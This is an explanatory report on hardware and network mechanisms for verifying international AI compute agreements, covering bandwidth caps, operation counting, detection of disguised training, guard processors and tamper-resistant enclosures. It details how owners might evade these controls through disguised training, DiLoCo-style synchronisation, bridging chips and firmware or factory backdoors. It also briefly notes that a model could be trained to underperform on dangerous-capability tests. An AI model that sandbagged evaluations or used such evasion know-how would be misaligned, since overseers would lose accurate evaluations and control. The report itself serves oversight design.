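Under RAND's "fixed set" proposal from 2024, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips, and its connection to all others is slow. The group can be large enough to run a model but too small to train a leading one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests building this by encrypting the links between chips, so that a chip can exchange usable data only with chips that have the right keys.

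### Bandwidth caps in the network

For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart proposed a version that would put the limit in the network equipment. A data centre would divide its chips into "pods" of 128, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody had changed the cables, and metal enclosures would block hidden radio links. The inspectors would not need to see the weights, the training data or the code.

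They calculated a possible cap from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights:

| Traffic of one pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB per second |
| Training with methods that communicate 10,000 times less | 13 MB per second |
| Inference, reading questions at full speed | 85 kB per second |
| Proposed cap (1 megabit per second) | 125 kB per second |

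The cap is high enough for text but would make even the more efficient kind of training about 100 times slower. Scher and Thiergart present the cap as an illustration because they had no data from the companies that run large services.

Pods can also divide a model by layers, with each pod holding some of the layers and passing its intermediate results to the next. This needs less communication than exchanging gradients. Even so, in the example, the cap would let through only about 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the pods could compress the data a hundredfold, compared with the 2.6 million tokens per second that Meta's training run processed.

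A strict cap also slows legitimate work. Loading Llama's weights into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allows occasional fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. The verifier has to supervise those transfers because they could also carry training updates.

The cap is easy to install but equally easy to remove. A country that left the agreement could quickly reconnect its chips, whereas a fixed set built into the chips would still restrict them.

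### A prototype on four chips

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two connected servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, during training and text inference. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second, while inference averaged around 10 kB per second. A cap of 1 MB per second would have allowed the inference but prevented the training from finishing in a reasonable time.

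Image traffic came close to the cap, peaking at 700 kB per second when the servers generated one image every two seconds. Short videos caused less traffic because each one took so long to compute. A busier image service could exceed the cap, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting each cluster's cap according to what the cluster does.

The prototype tests the idea but provides no security. The monitoring software ran on the same servers it was monitoring, so an owner could easily falsify its reports. The prototype also used four older chips on ordinary network cables, a setup very different from a modern data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to separate work by Amodo, which has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with dedicated network processors.

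The cap that Scher and Thiergart calculated for 128 chips in 2024 may already be too low. By one estimate, a rack of 72 newer chips running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, could read or write up to 10,000 tokens per second on each chip. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB per second for the rack, eleven times the cap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses Google's published token count to estimate that an average rack typically takes in less, about 20 kB per second. A cap based on the average would slow the service at busy times, but one based on the maximum would leave more room for training.

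### Counting operations

Metering would count the operations a chip performs, which a bandwidth cap does not limit. Lawmakers have used this count to set thresholds. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. An American order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Ansari points out that both relied on the developers' own figures.

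An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might reach 40% of that in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 97 days. No single chip's operation count would reveal a run of this size, so someone has to collect the counts from all the chips and find out which of them worked on the same model.

According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic to other GPUs and the main processor. Extra circuits could compare a counter with a maximum set by a licence and stop the chip when the counter reached that maximum.

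Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and engineers read them through the firmware to find out why a program is slow. But an owner who wants to hide a training run has a reason to falsify the readings, and he controls the software that reads the counters and passes on the results. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) specifies that the hardware would have to prevent the owner from switching the readings off, changing them or sending the verifier invented ones.

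Ansari therefore considers existing counters the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a dishonest owner. He would use them for domestic rules when cloud companies cooperate, and a separate guarantee processor when the stakes are higher.

Reading the most detailed counters can also slow programs too much for continuous monitoring, though the delay is acceptable for a brief test. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that reads them with Nvidia's debugging tool, which makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

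A correct count of operations doesn't show whether a chip was used for training or inference, because a chip that runs inference all year can perform as many operations as one that trains. The verifier also has to identify the type of work.

### Recognising training from outside the program

A monitor can detect signs of training without reading the program or its data. During training, chips do about three times as much arithmetic per token as in inference, because they also calculate the gradient, and they repeat the same cycle for weeks. A monitor can also recognize AI work in general by its instruction mix, since a large share of the instructions multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total.

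In an April 2026 review, Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips were. The data came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a 2021 collection of jobs from a university cluster. Nobody running those jobs was trying to hide anything, and Ansari found no systematic test against people who were.

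Three studies have since run such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine basic readings that every recent Nvidia chip provides once a second, such as power, temperature and memory in use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to recognise training. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. To simulate a disguise the verifier has never seen, they left one family out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that family.

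Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current with a coil-shaped probe instead of relying on the chip's own readings. He recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program, then tested four ways of making training look like inference.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied the electricity use of a whole data centre. When thousands of chips train in step, they all calculate and then all exchange data, so the total power rises and falls with each cycle. Their method tracks this rhythm even if it gradually speeds up or slows down, and needs a meter that takes only two readings per second. They tested it on simulated data, with eight ways of disguising training.

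| Study | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud data, reported by Ansari | 95% accuracy | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43 to 87% accuracy on the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three of four disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | For the best disguise, as few as 27% of five-minute periods detected, but at least 87% of day-long runs |

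These results are better for the verifier than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024. Most disguises failed, including ones the classifier was not trained on. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, the classifier's accuracy fell below 90% for only five of the 20 families, and it recognised at least 99.6% of the training runs that used several chips.

None of the three studies covers a real data centre whose owner has a state's resources. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine. About 3% of their honest runs caused a false alarm, so 10,000 honest jobs would produce around 300 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one in another way. A classifier trained on gaming chips often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so a verifier needs recordings from the kind of hardware it is checking. Gargiulo does not present his four disguises as a comprehensive test.

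Hiding training can also require much more computation. The best disguise against the power meter did not slow the chips down, but small training runs needed 93 to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. A state might accept that increase. Scher and Thiergart gave a similar but rougher example, in which inference keeps chips 20% busy and training keeps them 40% busy. An owner who slows training to match inference would then need twice as many chips or twice as much time.

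One proposal is to let inspectors see the code briefly. They would confirm that a cluster was running an approved model and record its power use and traffic. After that, the monitor would only have to check that the cluster's power use and traffic still matched the recording. An owner trying to disguise other work would have to match a much narrower range of behavior, but each new type of work would require another visit.

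### Training that rarely synchronises

The gap between training and inference results from current training methods, and researchers are working to close it for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that can train over slow links can combine data centres in different cities.

The best-known method for reducing communication during training is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google introduced in 2023. It trains copies of the model separately for many steps before averaging their changes. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them. Scher and Thiergart collected the early results, and the two newer sources each add one more.

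| Result | Model | Saving | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million weights | 500 times fewer synchronisations | Similar quality |
| Compressed gradients, 2023 | Further training of an existing model | 117 times less data | No loss |
| Open version of DiLoCo, 2024 | 1.1 billion weights | 125 times fewer synchronisations | Slightly worse |
| Google's later results, cited in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Size not given | About 2,000 times fewer synchronisations | Little loss |
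| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026 | 8 billion weights | About 100 times less data in total | Training still progressed |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran DiLoCo to see whether it would get past their monitor. DiLoCo cut the traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronisation still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, which was easy to tell from inference, so the monitor can detect a basic version of the method. Under a hard cap of 1 MB per second, sending the 100 GB would have taken about 28 hours, compared with less than an hour and a half for the original 10 TB at full speed.

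How far a cap slows training depends on how much the savings add up. Scher and Thiergart thought that a hundredfold saving from rarer synchronisation and another hundredfold from compression could probably be combined, though nobody had shown this for a large model. In the example of one trillion weights, compression would reduce each synchronisation from 4 TB to 40 GB. If a training step takes ten seconds and the copies can send data while they calculate, the slowdown is

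time to send the data ÷ time spent calculating between synchronisations

| Cap for each copy | 4 TB after every step | 40 GB after every 100 steps | 40 GB after every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 3,200 times slower | No slowdown | No slowdown |
| 1.4 MB/s, enough for a fast modern rack | 290,000 times slower | 29 times slower | 1.4 times slower |
| 1 Mbit/s | 3.2 million times slower | 320 times slower | 16 times slower |

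A cap at the speed of a good internet connection is therefore useless against an owner who combines these methods. A cap just above what inference needs still works in most cases. However, the last column assumes only one improvement beyond the 2024 estimate, and the middle cap has almost no margin left. Compressing input and output text would allow a lower cap and restore some of the margin. The last column is also optimistic for the owner, because the tests so far used much smaller models and the loss of quality may grow when a method has to save this much.

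Less frequent synchronisation could also make the power meter less effective. Kimpson and colleagues detect training in which all the chips keep the same rhythm, but copies of the model that train separately for hours don't need to stay in rhythm with each other.

### Large models need many linked chips

The fast group inside a fixed set or pod can't be very small, because a large model has to be spread over many chips. The proposal in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* is designed for a model of about six trillion weights, so it defines a pod as a whole rack of 72 chips, which share 13.5 TB of fast memory. It would limit traffic at the edge of each rack.

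Such a rack can also train models, because a fixed set doesn't prevent training inside the group. The fast links make that training efficient. The group's size limits only how much training its owner can do in a given time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on roughly 120 pods of 128 chips at once, so one pod would need about 120 times as long.

This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold improvement per year that Scher and Thiergart cite, a single pod could match Meta's original run in the same time after a little over four years, even without faster chips. A limit on group size can slow down whoever is trying to build the most advanced model, but it won't stop developers from eventually matching the capability of older ones.

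### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

The traffic figures above come mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily. In this method, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

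In reinforcement learning, a large share of the computation is inference, which the model uses to generate its attempts. Inference can run under a bandwidth cap, which restricts only the smaller part of the work that changes the weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that a cap alone would hardly slow this kind of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also list reinforcement learning among the main weaknesses of their mechanism and leave it to later work.

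They raise the same concern about small add-on weights that adapt an existing model. A 200 MB set takes 27 minutes to transfer under a 1 Mbit/s cap. Developers may also use more of their computation to have one model write training text for the next, and a cap would not stop that either.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three stricter checks, and its author expects any one of them to make training impractical with today's methods:

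- The verifier uses inference verification, which would expose a model in training because its answers differ from the declared model's. The check would have to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic for hidden data, compared with up to 0.5% in the tests described earlier.
- The verifier has the owner's chips erase their memory every few minutes, so that no half-trained model can build up there.
- The owner proves that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory.

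To prove how memory is used, the chips fill any memory the declared model doesn't need with random-looking data generated from an agreed seed. The verifier then requests randomly chosen pieces of that data. Generating a piece takes time, so a chip that returns one immediately must have had it in memory, and that memory can't also contain a secret model.

The author guesses that these checks would delay training by at least a year, because developers might need that long to find methods that get around them. He expects a much shorter delay if AI systems are already doing the research, since they might find new training methods quickly. He had studied the question for about a week, and nobody had built a strict enough version of the checks. In a later note, he thought recomputing answers and proving memory use were both feasible at short notice.

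*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues against the goal itself. A verifier who knew exactly how much of a country's computation went into training would still not know what the country was training or what it was using its models for. The paper argues that such totals would probably not be enough to guard against secret development, so an agreement would also need checks on the content of the work.

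### Chips and buildings for inference only

A chip that could not train at all would make most of this monitoring unnecessary. Companies already sell chips designed mainly for inference, but they don't deliberately make them bad at training. Scher and Thiergart note that some of these chips carry out operations in a fixed order and lack the operations needed to calculate gradients. These limits would stop many ordinary companies from training models on them.

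A state might find a substitute for operations missing from a chip or run them on other chips. Most of the arithmetic in both training and inference is multiplying large tables of numbers, so a designer can't simply leave that operation out. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to build a chip that is reliably useless for training, especially since researchers could adapt their training methods to it. They estimate that development would take two years or more, plus the time needed to replace a large share of the world's chips.

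Restricting a whole data center to inference is easier than restricting a single chip, because the restriction doesn't have to be in the chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. It says operators could build them now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency services and trials. The fixed software makes such a site unsuitable for a company that changes its models every few weeks.

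In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes converting an existing installation to inference only as a first demonstration. His taps would copy the traffic between machines so that a verifier could check its content and volume. They would cover some of what a simple cap misses, but he leaves open whether taps can handle the speed of these links and whether factories could make enough of them.

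### Buying time

Scher and Thiergart argue that a large training run is no longer worth attempting if a bandwidth cap makes it take 100 times as long, though they do not claim that a cap makes such runs impossible. At that rate, three months of training would take 25 years, and the owner would have to keep it secret throughout. Even a twofold or threefold slowdown helps a verifier somewhat, because the owner needs more chips and power, and each extra week is another opportunity for an inspection, a meter reading or an employee to expose the run.

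That may be enough for an agreement between two countries that each want a year's warning before the other pulls ahead, but not for a permanent ban on models above a certain capability, because training methods will keep improving while the installed hardware stays the same.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines the limits in this section. Its oversight body could restrict the links between chips, their rate of calculation and their memory speed to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. If the body decided that these methods no longer gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved checks would confirm that they stayed off.

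## A programmable guard processor beside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would put the limit in software, unlike a bandwidth cap or a fixed set, so the limit could change as training methods do. A smaller processor beside the AI chip would read the instructions and data going in and out and apply the current rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this the guarantee processor. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned that report and two companion reports.

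Petrie and colleagues designed the guard processor mainly for agreements between rival states. A government may accept limits on its own AI development if it can be sure that its rivals accept them too, but a state usually has to show foreigners its models and code to prove that it is complying. An inspector whom both sides trusted could look at everything and report only whether each side had kept the agreement. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could agree on such an inspector, so they want a device to do the inspection instead. They also expect the dangers of AI to become clear only gradually. If the device is programmable, states could respond to a new danger without negotiating a new treaty or replacing their chips.

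### Who sets the rule

The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor share a tamper-proof enclosure, which wipes the secret keys if someone breaks in. The guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data so that only the intended recipient can read it. The same hardware can give its owner or outsiders very different amounts of control:

| Set-up | What the guarantee processor does | Who decides |
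|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Signs claims about the chip's work | The owner, who may refuse to send them |
| Binding commitment | Enforces a rule that the owner cannot lift for a fixed time | The owner, until the commitment starts |
| Licence | Blocks certain work without approval | One or more governments |
| Shared ruleset | Enforces the same rules on every participant's chips | A quorum of states |

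David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEGs, originally wanted chips that enforced shared rules entirely by themselves, without authorities needing to know who owned them. He and his co-authors now consider this infeasible for early versions, because a chip cannot detect its user's intentions and nobody could trust a new enclosure enough to skip inspections. Those inspections require a register of chips and their owners.

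The guarantee processor's position determines what it can monitor. Building it into the AI chip would give it the best access, but Petrie and Aarne estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne would start with the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because a company other than the chipmaker can supply one. However, the faster NVLink traffic between chips bypasses this card. The card would also have to read the chips' memory, and a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings.

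### A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations on one training run

Suppose several states agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the H100's rate from the previous section, the run reaches the limit after about 289 days.

Each guarantee processor has to count all the work that went into the data on its chip, including work by other chips. A single running total would count some of that work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more, B has a correct total of 3,000. But if B sends its result back and A adds B's total to its own, A gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

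Petrie and Aarne solve this by keeping a separate count for each chip:

1. The operator switches all the chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. It counts the operations on its chip, for example from the chip's built-in counters or the instructions it receives.
3. When the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole table of counts.
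4. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own table. If both tables list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. It adds up the table to get the total.

In the example, A's table now lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, and the total stays at 3,000 no matter how often A and B exchange results. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the table for 10,000 chips is 280 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with the gigabytes chips typically exchange in training, though it could slow down programs that send many small messages.

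A chip may keep working while it sends a large file, which would make the attached count too low. The guarantee processor therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and stops the transfer if the chip exceeds it.

A developer could also stop just below the ceiling, save the weights and load them into a supposedly new run. To prevent this, the guarantee processor records the size and a fingerprint of all incoming data. The data can enter only after an auditor confirms where it came from or after a delay, perhaps of three months. Small amounts, such as users' questions, could enter immediately, but the processor would log them so that they could not add up unnoticed.

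With a three-month wait between runs, a developer would need ten runs and nine waits to reach 10²⁷ operations, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) A cluster of 100,000 chips could do that much work in 289 days without the rule, but would need about three years with it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of only seconds might be enough to slow down separate runs that secretly work together. That seems optimistic, because copies of a model trained with DiLoCo can go for hours without exchanging data.

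When the finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the detailed counts. The developer can keep this certificate private and have the processors produce a shorter one showing only that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty partner who checks the signature learns that the model stayed below the ceiling, but not the exact count, the model's design or its training data.

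A certificate for one model does not rule out the possibility that the developer secretly trained another. To rule that out, the certificates for all the work in the data centre, plus any idle time, have to add up to its capacity. The 10,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a hidden training run above the ceiling would leave about four-fifths of the year's capacity unaccounted for.

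If the guarantee processor only reports, training can continue past day 289, but the developer can no longer get a certificate that the run stayed below the ceiling. If it enforces the rule, it blocks the next operation that would take the total above 10²⁶. The states could also license a developer to continue, for example after an audit.

All this depends on each chip's own count being correct. The guarantee processor could check what the chip did by repeating a random sample of its calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the work. If an owner falsified 1,000 calculations and could not predict the sample, the processor would have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

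### Allowing only evaluated models

A ruleset could also restrict inference, for example by letting chips run only models that have passed a safety evaluation. Petrie and colleagues describe the parts of such a rule, which could work together like this:

1. The developer and an evaluator load the model and the test onto a flexHEG device. The evaluator cannot see the weights, the developer cannot see the questions, and both receive only the result.
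2. If the model passes, the approving authorities sign a fingerprint of it, along with the safeguards it must run with, such as a filter for dangerous requests.
3. When an operator loads a model, the guarantee processor calculates its fingerprint and looks for a matching signature. It blocks the model if there is none or if the safeguards are missing.
4. The weights leave the device only in encrypted form, and only approved flexHEG devices have the keys. This protects the weights from theft and keeps anyone from moving the model to an ordinary chip and removing the filter.

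Checking a signature is easy, but the signature is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous later, so permanent approvals are risky.

A developer could also combine several small models, each harmless enough to pass, into a more capable system. The guarantee processors could not easily detect that the models were part of one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than one large model, and suggest setting the limits lower to compensate.

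### How states would change a rule

A rule changes when the guarantee processor receives new firmware with enough valid signatures. If only the owner's signature counts, the owner can change the rule alone. Under an international agreement, the processor might require signatures from at least k of n states. Replacing the whole system could require more signatures than changing one number within an agreed range, such as lowering the ceiling from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

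To ensure that owners also install the update, each firmware version could expire after a set time, such as three months, or the chip could need regular licences that specify the oldest version allowed. As with the operating licences described earlier, the chip would not need an internet connection.

Choosing the voting rule is harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mainly considers a small group of powerful states that must all sign any new rule. Each state could then block a rule aimed at it, but the state most willing to take risks could also block every stricter safety rule.

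A supermajority rule would prevent one state from blocking a change that the rest want. But if a change needs seven of ten votes, the other states could together outvote any state with fewer than four. They might, for instance, slow down a type of chip that only their rival uses. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

Vetoes also mean that all the chips could stop if the states failed to agree on an update before the old firmware expired. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the states extend the old version. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two states could threaten to let the third state's firmware expire.

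The chips could instead fall back on a basic ruleset that always allowed small clusters or certain approved models. This would limit how much pressure anyone could put on an owner. But if that ruleset contained a security flaw, owners could refuse the update that fixed it.

### The cost of checking all the traffic

Ansari considers the performance cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open question. Petrie and Aarne have calculated only part of it. They estimate how much of an H100's computing power or energy would go into encrypting its data:

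| Data encrypted | Speed | Share of computing power or energy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic over PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB per second | About 0.5% |
| Traffic to other GPUs over NVLink | 900 GB per second | About 3% |
| All traffic to and from the chip's memory | 3,000 GB per second | About 11% |

The paper roughly estimates that developers could accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% under normal conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. Encrypting network traffic would stay within the 1 to 2% range, but encrypting memory traffic would need strong political support. The paper predicts that dedicated circuits would reduce the cost. If those circuits were too slow, the processors could authenticate only a random sample of the data, but this would leave the traffic readable.

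The calculation may be too optimistic for training, because confidential mode slowed training on Blackwell chips by more than 10% in the tests described earlier. Those tests did not include a guarantee processor checking rules, which would add to the delay. A design in which the processor only reads a copy of the traffic should cause less delay, but it could not block forbidden data before it arrived.

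### The same flaw in every chip

Ansari also warns that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply one, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie would accept duplication that raised the added cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But either bloc could then sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers, and a mistake in the shared specification would affect both processors.

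Updates can fix flaws in the firmware, but a state with a veto over updates could block them. If that state found a flaw, it could remove the limits from its own chips and refuse to sign any change to the rules, while its rivals remained bound by them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone could make a shared ruleset unacceptable to major states.

They conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. Any state could abandon it overnight, but if the others caught a state cheating, they could respond immediately without first breaking into their own chips. This makes cheating less rewarding. Reporting also gives governments no new power to shut down chips, although a government could still order companies to submit reports.

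In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways to check compliance rather than relying on one device. These include security features inside AI chips, power meters, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They class flexHEGs as network taps, like those in the previous section. Built-in security features reveal more about a chip's work, but the parties have to trust whoever made the chip. A tap can be added to chips that the parties do not trust, though the strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chip. If any of these tools can also enforce rules, they recommend requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

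### Rules that code can check

A rule based on counting operations is unusually simple, because the guarantee processor only has to add numbers. To check whether a developer is using a particular training method, the processor needs a record of which calculations the chips did and how data moved between them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this record grows by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or 1 GB per second for 100,000 chips. No single guarantee processor could store the full record for long, so the processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves.

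The record may be much larger than Petrie and Aarne estimate. They assume that each chip receives ten instructions per second, at 1 kilobyte each. In one of the Blackwell inference tests described earlier, the CPU sent about 185 commands every 4.5 milliseconds, or 41,000 per second. Training uses larger calculations and many commands repeat, so a good format could shorten the record considerably, but their figure is a poor basis for designing the hardware.

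Even a complete record does not show how someone will use the result. A program that finds security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the chips could block only a few clearly defined kinds of training, while people review test results for other powerful models. Baker and colleagues add that even a rule that chips can check perfectly, such as a limit on operations, might not reduce the danger that led states to adopt it.

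### What engineers have built so far

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail from outside. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the equipment and could confirm other evidence, but the processor cannot determine from them which model is running or where its data came from. Such a prototype therefore does not test the more ambitious functions, such as tracing work across a cluster or blocking a forbidden operation.

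Engineers have also tested some of these functions on ordinary hardware. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype that used confidential computing to evaluate a model while keeping both the model and the test secret. In 2025 the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing signed records of how a model was trained. They relied on security features of existing processors, which an owner with physical access may be able to defeat. Amodo's bandwidth limiter, mentioned in the previous section, applies a much simpler rule.

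Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies they proposed still had to be built or tested against attack. Ansari's April 2026 review cites other researchers' assessment that on-chip mechanisms lacked working prototypes.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working system. Their estimates for its four parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, before integration. If the equipment proved easy to add to existing servers, deployment could follow within two to four years. They had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, because after 2030 developers may still be using data centres built this decade.

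## Protecting the controls from the chip's owner

Guarantee processors, operating licences and location checks all fail if the chip's owner can remove the circuit that enforces the rule or copy the key that identifies the chip. Engineers have long defended small, slow devices such as smart cards against the people who hold them, but they have much less experience defending AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts and run at more than a billion cycles per second.

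*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues wrote after a workshop with hardware-security researchers in August 2024, sorts protections by what they achieve. A tamper-proof device is one that no relevant attacker can afford to defeat, while a tamper-resistant one is too expensive for only some of them to defeat. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys. Whether a device counts as tamper-proof depends on the attacker, so an enclosure that keeps out any smuggler may only slow down a state.

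### Attacks on one chip and on 10,000

An owner who unlocks a single chip gains little, because training a leading model takes thousands. The amount of work needed to repeat a successful attack on other chips therefore matters most.

| Threat | What the owner gains | Main defence | From one chip to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Software that ignores the rule | Secure boot and signed updates | Spreads easily, because one flaw can open every chip with the same firmware |
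| Induced faults | An error that makes the chip skip a check | Sensors that detect abnormal voltage | Needs equipment and work for each chip |
| Probing or editing the circuits | The chip's key, or a chip without the control | Enclosures that erase keys; controls spread across the chip | Very slow, and needs a specialised laboratory |
| Measuring power use or emissions | The chip's key | Calculations that don't reveal the key through their timing or power use | Has to start again with each chip, if every chip has its own key |
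| A backdoor added in design or manufacture | A hidden way around the control | Inspection of sample chips; oversight of the factory | Reaches a whole production run at once |

Ansari matches these threats to three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid a licence fee or a reporting duty would mostly look for firmware weaknesses, which secure boot and signed updates can largely prevent. Well-funded groups outside government could also buy tools for measuring chips or inducing faults, and would use them on selected chips. Only states have the laboratories to edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip, and Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would do this thousands of times. If each laboratory needed a week per chip, for instance, 20 laboratories would take almost ten years to process 10,000 chips.

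He therefore thinks the more serious threat from states is a backdoor added before the chips leave the factory. Laboratory attacks may also get cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues point out that prices are falling for electron microscopes and the ion-beam machines used to alter finished chips. It would be hard to keep these tools off the market because chipmakers need similar ones to find out why chips fail.

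An attack that doesn't scale can still defeat some controls. A smuggler who wants to fake the location of 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys. But to defeat a fixed set, which allows fast links only within a preset group of chips, the owner might need to break just a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that these devices could act as a bridge and pass the averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. The owner might therefore find the attack worthwhile even if each chip were very expensive to break.

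### Enclosures that erase their keys

The usual defence against probing is an enclosure with a mesh of fine conductors, which a circuit inside constantly monitors. Cutting or moving the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the circuit then erases the keys, as in some commercial hardware security modules. Another design sends radio waves through the enclosure's interior and detects changes in how they reflect. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an AI chip could go further and disable itself permanently, for example by blowing fuses.

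An electronic alarm needs a battery or some other permanent power supply, even during shipping. Otherwise, the owner can unplug the server and open the enclosure without setting off the alarm.

Engineers can derive the key from small manufacturing irregularities that differ from one enclosure to the next, so the device doesn't have to store the key while the power is off. When the power comes on, the device measures these irregularities with sensors, computes the key and uses it to decrypt its other secrets. If someone has drilled into the enclosure in the meantime, the measurements no longer match, so the device computes the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. While running, the device uses the same sensors to check for break-ins.

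O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested the existing techniques on chips like those used for AI training. Cooling is difficult because a server with eight AI chips gives off several kilowatts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without creating a way in. A sealed enclosure also keeps technicians from repairing the server.

False alarms are harder to tolerate in a large cluster. Suppose each enclosure has one false alarm in ten years:

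10,000 chips ÷ 3,650 days ≈ 2.7 false alarms per day

If every alarm erased a chip's keys, a training run on 10,000 chips would lose a chip about every nine hours, and a run on 100,000 chips would lose more than one an hour. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but that would make them easier to fool.

### Why fast AI chips are hard to harden

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for their 2025 study of verification, list six reasons to doubt that security features in AI chips would hold.

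The first is the industry's mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certificate. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024. The record is better for some products, such as the iPhone. Breaking its secure boot was common in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

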